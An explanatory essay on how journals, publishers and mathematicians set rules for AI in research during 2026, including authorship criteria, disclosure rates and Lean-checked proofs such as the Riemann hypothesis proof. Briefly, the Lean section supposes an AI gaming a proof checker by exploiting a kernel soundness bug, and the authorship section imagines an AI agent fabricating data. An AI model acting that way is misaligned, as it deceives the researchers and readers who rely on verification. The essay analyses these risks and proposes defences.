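*Final approval.* An author must approve the version that the journal publishes. The agent could print a sentence of approval, but Resnik and colleagues argue that valid consent requires someone who can make informed choices based on their own values. A human co-author can also hold up publication by refusing to approve a paper, whereas a scientist whose agent refused could rerun it or switch to another agent.

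An author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity. An AI agent has nothing to lose by breaking this promise, and its developer may have withdrawn the model by the time a reader finds a mistake.

*Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, from the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), also singles out final approval and accountability as the authorship criteria that chatbots fail. Neither depends on the quality of the research, so better research alone would not qualify an AI system. Some publishers nevertheless left room to change their minds. An earlier Springer policy, reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, stated that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria".

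The criteria can also exclude the scientist. ICMJE does not consider general supervision of a research group enough for authorship, and it would be odd to treat supervising a program more generously. If the scientist had only typed a request and approved the result, the agent would fail the last two criteria and the scientist would fail the first, so the paper would have no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues would require the scientist to do more, preferably from the start. If it is too late for that, a person could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment.

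The authorship rule therefore also limits, at least formally, how much of the research people may hand over to AI. In practice, ICMJE lets the authors decide who meets the criteria and does not expect editors to settle disputes about it. It also allows a group to sign under a collective name if the members who take responsibility are identifiable, so a paper signed only "OpenAI" would not qualify.

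### Does an author have to be a moral agent?

Journals could deal with research agents by dropping accountability from their authorship criteria. At least one scientific meeting, Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, has required authors to list AI as the first author, according to He and Bu (2025) in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*.

Resnik and colleagues, in *Frontiers in Genetics*, oppose AI authorship because they think authorship requires moral responsibility. They compare an AI agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but nobody holds the child morally responsible, because a child of that age cannot yet act on moral principles. The parent is responsible because they had a duty to watch the child. Similarly, an AI agent can cause an error in a paper, but the scientist who used it has to answer for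 the error.

In their view, a moral agent must understand its duties and be internally motivated to act on them. They find too little evidence that any current AI system meets either condition, since these systems may lack consciousness, a personal history and emotions such as shame. They also object to calling these systems "scientists", because a scientific community consists of people who share values such as honesty and agree to abide by them.

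They admit that philosophers disagree and that future systems might qualify. They do not think this possibility should affect present policy, just as the fact that an eight-year-old will probably grow up does not entitle the child to vote now. They also think legal recognition would not be enough, since corporations have had legal rights in the United States for more than 130 years and patent law still does not recognise them as inventors. This point also shows a weakness in COPE's reasoning about conflicts of interest and copyright, which depends on AI not being a legal entity. Legislators could change that without making AI any more responsible.

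Whether or not machines can be moral agents, journals have enough reason to require that a paper name, alongside any AI, a person or company that can be held accountable. Even if a future system understood its duties, an editor who found invented data in its paper would still want someone whom the university could investigate and the journal could bar from submitting again.

### Co-authors who cannot vouch for the whole paper

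In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy makes a different argument against the rule. He agrees that AI cannot answer for a paper but denies that scientific authors have to. Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors illustrates the point. If people can be authors without being able to answer for the paper, it seems inconsistent to exclude AI for the same inability.

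Levy sees three options. Journals could drop responsibility as a criterion for authorship. They could keep it and exclude AI, but this would substantially change how scientists assign authorship. Or they could require each author to be responsible only for their own intellectual contribution.

ICMJE's rule already allows for part of the objection. It requires authors to make sure that questions get an answer, to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in those co-authors' integrity, but not every author has to be able to explain every result. Suppose a surgeon, a statistician and a biochemist publish a clinical trial, and a reader notices an impossible value in the blood tests. The surgeon may not know what went wrong, but can ask the biochemist, who ran the tests and has to explain them.

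Heidari and Mohseni replied to Hardwig that if an AI agent did the biochemist's work, there may be nobody to ask about it. Levy is right that scientists do not each vouch for the whole paper, but in a well-run team each part has somebody who can vouch for it. Listing the AI as an author would not supply that person.

Banning AI authors does not ensure that the human authors can check the work. A surgeon without training in biochemistry used to need a biochemist as a co-author, but can now produce the same paper with an agent and sign it. The surgeon may not be competent to check that work, and the ban may even make the paper look better supported than it is. ICMJE's January 2026 revision partly addresses this problem by adding that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and that editors may ask which authors took part in the analysis (ICMJE, 2026). But access to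 the data is of limited use to an author who cannot tell whether the analysis is right.

Resnik and colleagues try to make the signature mean more by giving human authors three duties:

- *Oversight.* Scientists should stay involved throughout and treat the agent as they would a graduate student, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback.
- *Disclosure.* They should report what the agent contributed, along with its name, version and training data, in a prominent place and in plain language.
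- *Accountability after publication.* They should answer questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct.

The required oversight uses up some of the time the agent saves. Resnik and colleagues accept this for now, but they expect that some routine work, such as carbon dating or screening molecules, may eventually need much less supervision. Part of the disclosure duty is unrealistic because companies often keep their training data secret, so scientists cannot report it.

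The proposed duty of accountability is stricter than what scientists expect of each other. A laboratory head does not usually take full responsibility for a student who invents data, but under this proposal a scientist would take it for an AI agent that did so. Resnik and colleagues concede that this may look harsh, but argue that a student can be held to account, whereas nobody would be responsible for the agent's fabrication if the scientist were not. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct when someone acted recklessly without intending to deceive, and Resnik and colleagues think that using AI output without reviewing it would count as reckless. They know of no precedent for such a charge and want clearer guidance on what separates carelessness from recklessness.

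### What publishers changed in 2026

A ban on AI authors leaves open which parts of the work AI may do. Several publishers addressed that question during 2026. The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) introduced its first AI policy in July. Akira Kato's *Generating the New World* (2026), a critical essay on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, sets out the policy's main terms. On September 10 two large publishers announced new guidance, described in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* and Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). Routledge's *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), published on December 2, explains how the publisher PLOS updated its policies on AI use and disclosure.

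Zhang (2026), in *当学术期刊集体给AI“立规矩”*, an article in the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, reports that at least five Chinese journals published rules on AI within about two weeks in August. On August 19, the journals in a national programme for leading science periodicals issued a joint initiative. It calls on authors to declare what they used AI for and how much it was involved, so that responsibility can be traced. None of the journals banned AI completely.

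| Policy | What AI may do | Main restrictions | What authors disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EJIL | Complement the authors' own thinking | It may not contribute so much that a human in its place would deserve co-authorship | Their use of generative AI |
| Springer Nature | Improve language and clean data; with closer oversight, suggest methods or help interpret results | It may not generate conclusions | Their use of AI, with more transparency where it affects interpretation |
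| Oxford University Press | Contribute to books and articles if the authors verify its output | Authors take particular care with unpublished, copyrighted or sensitive material | Any significant use, and how it contributed |
| *Zhongguo Jingji Wenti* (a Chinese economics journal) | Help search the literature, proofread, polish and format | It may not fabricate or alter data, cases, sources or results | How they used AI |

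The Chinese journal *Xiaofei Jingji*, which covers the economics of consumption, forbids papers in which AI took the lead in writing, rewriting or piecing together the text. The social science journal of Beijing Technology and Business University accepts only natural persons with legal capacity as authors. It rules out AI as first, corresponding or contributing author, and as the institution that the paper credits.

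Springer Nature's approach depends on how much a use of AI could affect the result. Correcting grammar is low-risk, while suggesting a method needs more scrutiny. The publisher permits AI to help interpret results but forbids it to generate conclusions, and the boundary between the two is difficult to draw. Suppose an author gives a model a table of trial results, and it produces a sentence saying that the drug reduced relapses, but only in younger patients. The model has helped with interpretation if the author then tests that claim against the data, but it has generated a conclusion if the author just pastes the sentence into the paper's last paragraph. The published sentence could be identical in both cases, so an editor would need to know whether the author tested the claim.

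EJIL's policy is stricter. The named authors must make a significant intellectual contribution that clearly outweighs that of AI. They fail this test if AI did work that would have earned a person co-authorship. The usual rule allows a scholar who meets the other criteria to take responsibility for a paper that AI largely wrote. EJIL would reject that paper even if the scholar could defend every line. Oxford University Press publishes EJIL, so journals from the same publisher can differ considerably in how much AI they allow.

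Kato doubts that anyone can apply the test. EJIL tells readers to interpret it by analogy with accepted practice on authorship, but legal scholars do not agree on when a research assistant deserves co-authorship rather than thanks. Even collecting literature involves judging what is relevant. The people involved may be able to settle the question by discussing it at the outset, but an editor who was not there has much less information. Kato also worries that an unclear standard with severe penalties will discourage scholars from using AI in ways that would improve their work.

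The criticism of the test is persuasive for papers near the boundary. It is less persuasive when a scholar typed one request and submitted the reply, because most people would agree that the AI had done the thinking. EJIL could keep the test for such extreme cases and rely on disclosure for the rest. Kato's broader objection is that the policy could hold back a necessary change in scholarship. That objection applies only if scholars can hand over much of the thinking without losing something valuable, and Heidari and Mohseni deny that they can.

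University presses made a more general commitment in November. Seven of them, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched a University Press Charter that grew out of summer talks between British and North American institutions, according to *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* (Albanese, 2026). Mandy Hill, who runs Cambridge University Press, said one reason for the charter was that researchers were producing more papers more quickly while some publishers neglected peer review. The launch announcement counted 108 signatories from 26 countries, while *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (Association of University Presses, 2026) gives 138 from 31.

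Two announcements of the charter summarise its pledge on AI differently. Lord (2026), in *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing*, describes it as a pledge to keep human judgment at the centre of AI, while the association describes it as a pledge to keep human judgment at the centre of the presses' work. A press that moved most of its editing to AI, with a person in charge of each program, could claim to satisfy the first version but would have trouble with the second. Neither version reserves any particular task for people. The charter invites presses to demonstrate the steps they have taken, so it will matter mainly if they adopt more specific rules of their own.

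### Reviewers and editors

The rules for reviewers and editors start with confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot gives an outside company someone else's unpublished work. ICMJE treats a submitted manuscript as a privileged communication and forbids editors and reviewers from uploading it to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors give explicit permission.

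ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before they use AI to help with a review. They should then tell the journal they used it and make sure the content is valid. At most journals, the reviewer sends a recommendation to an editor, who knows the reviewer's name even if the authors do not. The editor makes the decision and signs the letter to the authors. ICMJE's rules do not change this arrangement, so a reviewer cannot excuse a bad report by saying that a model wrote it.

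Confidentiality rules do not, however, ensure that a human makes the judgment. If a journal ran a model on its own secure computers, a reviewer with permission could use it without exposing the manuscript. ICMJE's provisions for reviewers and editors would then require disclosure and checking, but they do not explicitly ban letting the model form the opinion. Springer Nature reserves that task for humans by forbidding reviewers to delegate peer review to AI, although it allows AI to help structure their comments. *Xiaofei Jingji* does the same by forbidding AI to replace the reviewer in substantive reviewing.

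The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS, 2026) goes further than this: its referees and editors may never use AI to formulate a report or share any portion of a manuscript with AI. The ban on sharing covers Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, so the journal cannot use it to check submissions. The editors call the policy precautionary because they consider it less risky to be too strict than too permissive, and they expect to revise it. They also describe philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding. This second reason would still apply if AI reports became more accurate than human ones.

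PREreview, a platform for reviews of preprints (papers made public before any journal has assessed them), cannot rely on confidentiality in the same way, but it still expects every review to have a human author. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, explains that the platform revisited its policy after finding reviews that seemed to come from AI but did not declare it. Other reviewers declared their use of AI but published several reviews very quickly. The platform wants to make AI use visible without punishing people for it. The fast reviews show why disclosure alone may not be enough, because a person can honestly declare that AI helped and still have done very little of the reviewing.

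ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* requires editors to ask authors about AI, to tell them if the journal uses it for copy-editing, and to take responsibility for the accuracy of AI-generated extras such as podcasts and patient summaries. *Zhongguo Jingji Wenti* lets its editors use AI to proofread and check formats, but not to change a paper's central claims or results without authorisation.

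ICMJE also wants anyone who uses AI during the editorial process to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. This could help when three referees consult the same model, because an editor who sees the same tool named in all three reports can seek another opinion. But it works only if the referees are truthful, and a referee who has broken the journal's rules has a reason to hide their AI use.

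### How many authors disclose

In a *PNAS* study, He and Bu tried to measure whether authors follow the disclosure rules. They started with 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields. One AI model sorted the journals' policies into four groups, a second model checked the results, and people settled the disagreements. As of January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy the researchers could identify, 27 prohibited AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure.

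They then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025, working mostly from the abstracts. Their statistical method estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers but cannot show whether any one paper contains it. The share rose sharply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

He and Bu could count disclosures only in the 164,579 papers for which they had full texts. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed in the methods or acknowledgments that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. For the first quarter of 2025, He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

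The 0.1% is a share of all the papers, including those whose authors did not use AI, so it does not mean that 99.9% of authors broke a rule. It also covers only help with writing, and some of those authors may have used AI only to correct their grammar, which the method cannot distinguish from having it write whole passages. The count may also have missed some disclosures, because the 76 come from the methods and acknowledgments, while He and Bu found that journals often ask for a statement just before the references, and some ask for it in the cover letter.

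*How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters with higher figures. In manuscripts submitted to the *JAMA* and *BMJ* groups of medical journals, 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they cover different journals and count submissions rather than published papers. According to the summary, even the higher figures probably understate AI use. If an estimate of 40 users for every disclosure were several times too high, there would still be a large gap between use and disclosure.

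The study is weaker evidence that the policies had no effect. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect papers already in preparation. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from those journals, which is roughly the proportion to expect if the policies made no difference. But the comparison is not conclusive, because there were only 76 disclosures and the journals were of very different sizes.

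He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure what they have to disclose and afraid of how others will react. An Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers supports both explanations. It found that 74% were unclear about which uses to disclose, and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Clearer rules would reduce the uncertainty but could make the fear worse, because authors would know exactly which admissions a suspicious referee will read.

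Some rules are specific. *AI and authorship* requires authors to give the tool's name, version and provider, the dates they used it, and the tasks involved. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* lets journals ask authors for their prompts and output, which an editor could check. But only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford survey kept a record of their AI use as they worked, so many honest authors would have to reconstruct these details from memory.

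## Mathematics: computer-checked proofs and the Leiden Declaration

A journal editor usually has to trust authors who say they checked an AI system's output. In mathematics this is sometimes unnecessary, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Mathematicians therefore have less need than anyone else for limits on AI that are meant to catch errors. They still wrote limits on AI during 2026, mostly about matters that a computer can't check.

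### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof-checking program most popular with mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Take the old theorem that there is no largest prime number. A Lean check of it has five parts:

1. *The statement.* Someone writes the theorem in Lean: for every whole number N, there is a prime p greater than N.
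2. *The definitions.* "Prime" in that line refers to a definition, which refers to divisibility, which refers to multiplication, and so on down to the foundations. Most authors take their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
3. *The proof.* Multiply all the numbers from 1 to N, add 1, and take a prime p that divides the result. If p were no greater than N, it would also divide the product, so it would divide the difference, which is 1, and no prime does. A person or an AI system writes this argument as code, and Lean expands ("compiles") the code into a record of every inference.
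4. *The kernel.* A small program called the kernel goes through the record and confirms that each inference follows from the rules of logic. A single bad inference makes it reject the proof.
5. *The axioms.* Lean lists whatever the proof assumes without proving. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. If the author left a gap, it appears in the list as an extra assumption.

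An AI system may have found the proof by guesswork, and the software that expands the code may have faults, but the kernel should reject a faulty record. The main concern is therefore a flaw in the kernel itself. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses this concern in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let the kernel accept a false proof, and an AI system whose training rewards accepted proofs might exploit another one. The remedy is to check the same record with several independently written kernels, since they are unlikely to share a flaw.

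Until recently, most mathematicians avoided formal proofs because writing them took so much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot tell whether the statement is the one that mathematicians had in mind. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Here are two attempts to write it in Lean:

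```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)
```

The first line correctly requires, for every N, a p such that p is greater than N *and* both p and p + 2 are prime. The second line has an arrow in place of the first "and", so it only requires a p such that *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. Choosing p = 0 proves this, because zero is never greater than N, and in logic an "if" sentence whose condition is false counts as true. The kernel would correctly accept this one-line proof, although it has nothing to do with primes.

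Buzzard gives an example of a mistake with the opposite effect. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless author might state it for all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and no proof of it will compile. Failed proofs therefore tend to reveal mistakes that make a theorem false, but not mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

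OpenAI's October release had a milder version of the problem. It consisted of 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Among 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. Paper 194 is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had described the files as code that went with the papers and had never claimed that they always covered the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that they did.

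Reading the formal statement is quick for Fermat's Last Theorem but very slow for some other results. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. He writes that Axiom's proof of the theorem is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. Presumably a wrong definition would have left a real group off the list and made the theorem false. The proof is therefore good evidence against a definition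 that is too narrow, but it would not expose one that is too broad.

So people's remaining job is to choose and vet the definitions, and AI can now produce formal mathematics much faster than they can do that. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal code, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, because they expect that rushing would do lasting damage.

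### How the Riemann hypothesis proof was accepted

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which control how evenly the primes are spread. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. An expert has to recognise that excluding this point is harmless.

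*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Levent Alpöge's announcement on November 20, 2026 consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified the result.

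| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
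| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Formal proofs show that two of the checkers cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Mathematicians already rely on set theory, so they need to trust very little that is new. The checkers also worked from an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

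Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an outside check of the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which they rest. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped both to find the proof and to check it. The kernels determined the result, so the check did not rely on Claude's opinion, which would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could run them again, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT, among others, carried out separate checks.

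On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has a readable edition of 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, which is less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted the compact edition after a five-hour run. More people can check a shorter proof. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. An outside check is less independent when it has to run on a computer borrowed from the company that made the claim.

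A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, shows how the older method compares. Torres writes that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that readers had reported problems, which AI models had helped them find. Someone still has to work out how serious each problem is.

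Alpöge's proof is fully accepted as true, though no journal or referee took part in accepting it. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, the theorem is verified but not yet understood. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on November 25 that the proof still lacked a full explanation for human readers and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, is still a working draft. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright.

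### Trusting an AI and trusting a certificate

Someone who believes a model's claim to have proved a theorem is relying on the model's record and treating the model as an epistemic authority. Anyone with a big enough computer can test a formal proof, however, and the result would be the same even if the model were careless or dishonest. This satisfies Jonathan Rauch's rule against personal authority, since neither the source of the proof nor the identity of the checker affects the result. When mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof, they let AI produce a theorem but not certify it.

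Most people will never run the check and have to believe the experts who did. But those experts are numerous and identifiable, and any of them could have embarrassed the others by finding a fault.

Human authors can get the same certificate. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI to translate papers into Lean and check them, and links to instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model. Because the AI does the translating, the Lean proof may not match the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with both a Lean version and a written version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in a paper summarised by Torres, show that the two do not correspond. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but it does not verify the written argument. A referee who accepted that argument because "Lean checked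 it" would be taking an AI's word for it. The Riemann proof avoided this problem only because it had no written version.

### The Leiden Declaration

A certificate also does not settle who deserves credit for a theorem, whose earlier ideas it used, or whether anyone can explain it. These are the main concerns of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published on June 2. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others discussed machine-made mathematics. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Sloman (2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that no other text so short had involved so much debate. More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration, and the International Mathematical Union, the field's main world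 body, has endorsed it.

Three of its recommendations limit AI authority. The first is that responsibility for published work "remains exclusively with the human authors", however much of it they automated. This covers the correctness of the arguments and the completeness and accuracy of the citations. Correctness has become fairly easy to show for a theorem with a formal proof, because the authors can point to the certificate. Citing sources completely and accurately has become harder, because Lean does not record who first had an idea and models often return other people's ideas without attribution. Authors who cannot trace the sources of a result are supposed to say so in the paper. With the Riemann proof, an outsider did some of this work, and Rubinstein's guide now includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses.

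The second limit is that credit should go to people, not automated systems. Journals bar AI authors mainly because an AI system cannot take responsibility. The Leiden group also objects on grounds of fairness, because AI may hide the collective human work behind a result but does not replace it. A model that proves a theorem has learned from thousands of papers, and if the model gets the credit, the people who wrote those papers get none.

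The third is addressed to mathematical societies and other organisations, which might demand human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission when they set policies for automated results. The word "might" makes these suggestions, and "human descriptions" could mean descriptions written by people or ones that people can follow. Rubinstein wrote the Riemann guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, so it might fail on the first reading and pass on the second. The second seems closer to the purpose, provided that a named person can also answer questions about the text. An organisation that adopts the idea should state this explicitly.

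The group also wants results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. It accepts press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review and community scrutiny, but not as a replacement. The Riemann proof came out on a personal website, and scrutiny followed within a day, which was possible only because the proof was formal. Somebody still has to read the arguments in the half of OpenAI's October papers that had no Lean code, and three of those have already been retracted because of a sign error.

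Nobody can enforce the declaration, so its influence depends on how many journals and societies turn its recommendations into rules. The group acknowledges that mathematicians have no formal role in AI companies' decisions. The declaration also reflects the technology of May 2026, before the largest results.

### Who signs, and who discloses

The two companies with the most prominent results do not follow the rule on credit. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

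OpenAI's practice names a body that can withdraw a paper and has a reputation to protect, but readers can't tell from it which person to ask about a doubtful step, or how much of the work people did. Anthropic's practice records more candidly where the ideas came from, but the name "Claude" doesn't help a reader who finds a missing citation. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof under a human name and acknowledged Claude's part, which works better than either. The difficulty is that one line at the top of a paper is used both to record who found the result and to identify who answers for it. If a paper stated the two separately, it would matter much less whether Claude appeared in the first.

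The Leiden group also asks authors to add a section to each paper disclosing the tools they used. Mathematicians disclose AI use far more often than the researchers He and Bu studied. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to the same Quanta article.

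The comparison with He and Bu's older and narrower count is loose. The rise within 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the models improved a great deal between April and August, so more mathematicians had AI use to disclose, and the declaration appeared in the middle of that period and may have made some of them more willing to disclose it. None of these figures measures how many authors used AI without disclosing it.

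In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a professor at Ghent University, describes checking every new preprint in two fields during one week in September for an AI statement. De Bie also set out to write politely to authors about their responsibility to report their methods. No journal has the staff to do this for every paper, but a message from a colleague may affect an author more than a journal policy.

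Disclosing AI use helps readers judge whether the author can explain the proof and whose ideas may have gone uncredited. If the proof is formal, readers don't need the disclosure to know that the theorem is true. If it is an ordinary written proof, the disclosure also warns the referee to look for steps that are fluent but wrong, which the Leiden group considers one of the main dangers of AI-generated arguments.

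### The Fields medallists' statement and its critics

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark. They think this harms mathematics even when the solutions are correct.

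The medallists argue that famous problems used to serve as landmarks, because anyone who solved one after everyone else had failed had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea, until it could go into a textbook. The medallists regard the solution as only a "tool and proxy" for this understanding. AI can produce the solution without the understanding, and companies often rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited earlier work. The medallists add that mathematicians must be willing to develop new ideas and pass them on, and that students also learn by working on problems.

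This applies the general argument from understanding to one field, and the Riemann proof fits it closely. Checkers confirmed in a day that the theorem is true, but the work of explaining it has barely begun. The statement calls on mathematicians, companies and society to deal with the problem urgently, without proposing any rule for what a journal or a company should do differently.

By September 16 more than 7,200 people had signed, but some prominent mathematicians had not. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who agrees that mathematics is in crisis, objects to the ranking of goals. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, and those with the opposite priority. Gowers thinks having both has been good for the subject, and doesn't want to tell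 a large share of mathematicians, Gowers included, that their temperament is wrong. A journal that refused every proof nobody could yet explain would be imposing one group's preference on the other.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But Nguyen argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they had not fully understood. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took several decades and ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could absorb. Nguyen therefore sees a formally verified machine proof as one more reliable tool, and compares the change to the way satellite navigation replaced the old skill of finding longitude, which nobody misses.

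The comparison with the classification is strong because it shows that mathematicians never required each person to understand everything. The comparison with navigation is weaker. Sailors can ignore how the satellites work because engineers know, but by the end of November nobody had published an equivalent account of the Riemann proof. But this gap may close faster than the medallists feared. It took five days to produce a version of the proof less than half a percent as long, and AI did part of that work too.

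M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, makes a different criticism of the statement in the same publication. Doğan completely agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long hired people by counting their papers. Doğan writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This seems right, and suggests that a limit on AI would achieve little if young mathematicians still needed a long list of theorems to get a job.

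András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, shares the fear for mathematicians' jobs but wants to separate it from the question of what mathematics is for. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Juhász argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but against keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Juhász welcomes new mathematics whether it comes from people, AI or both.

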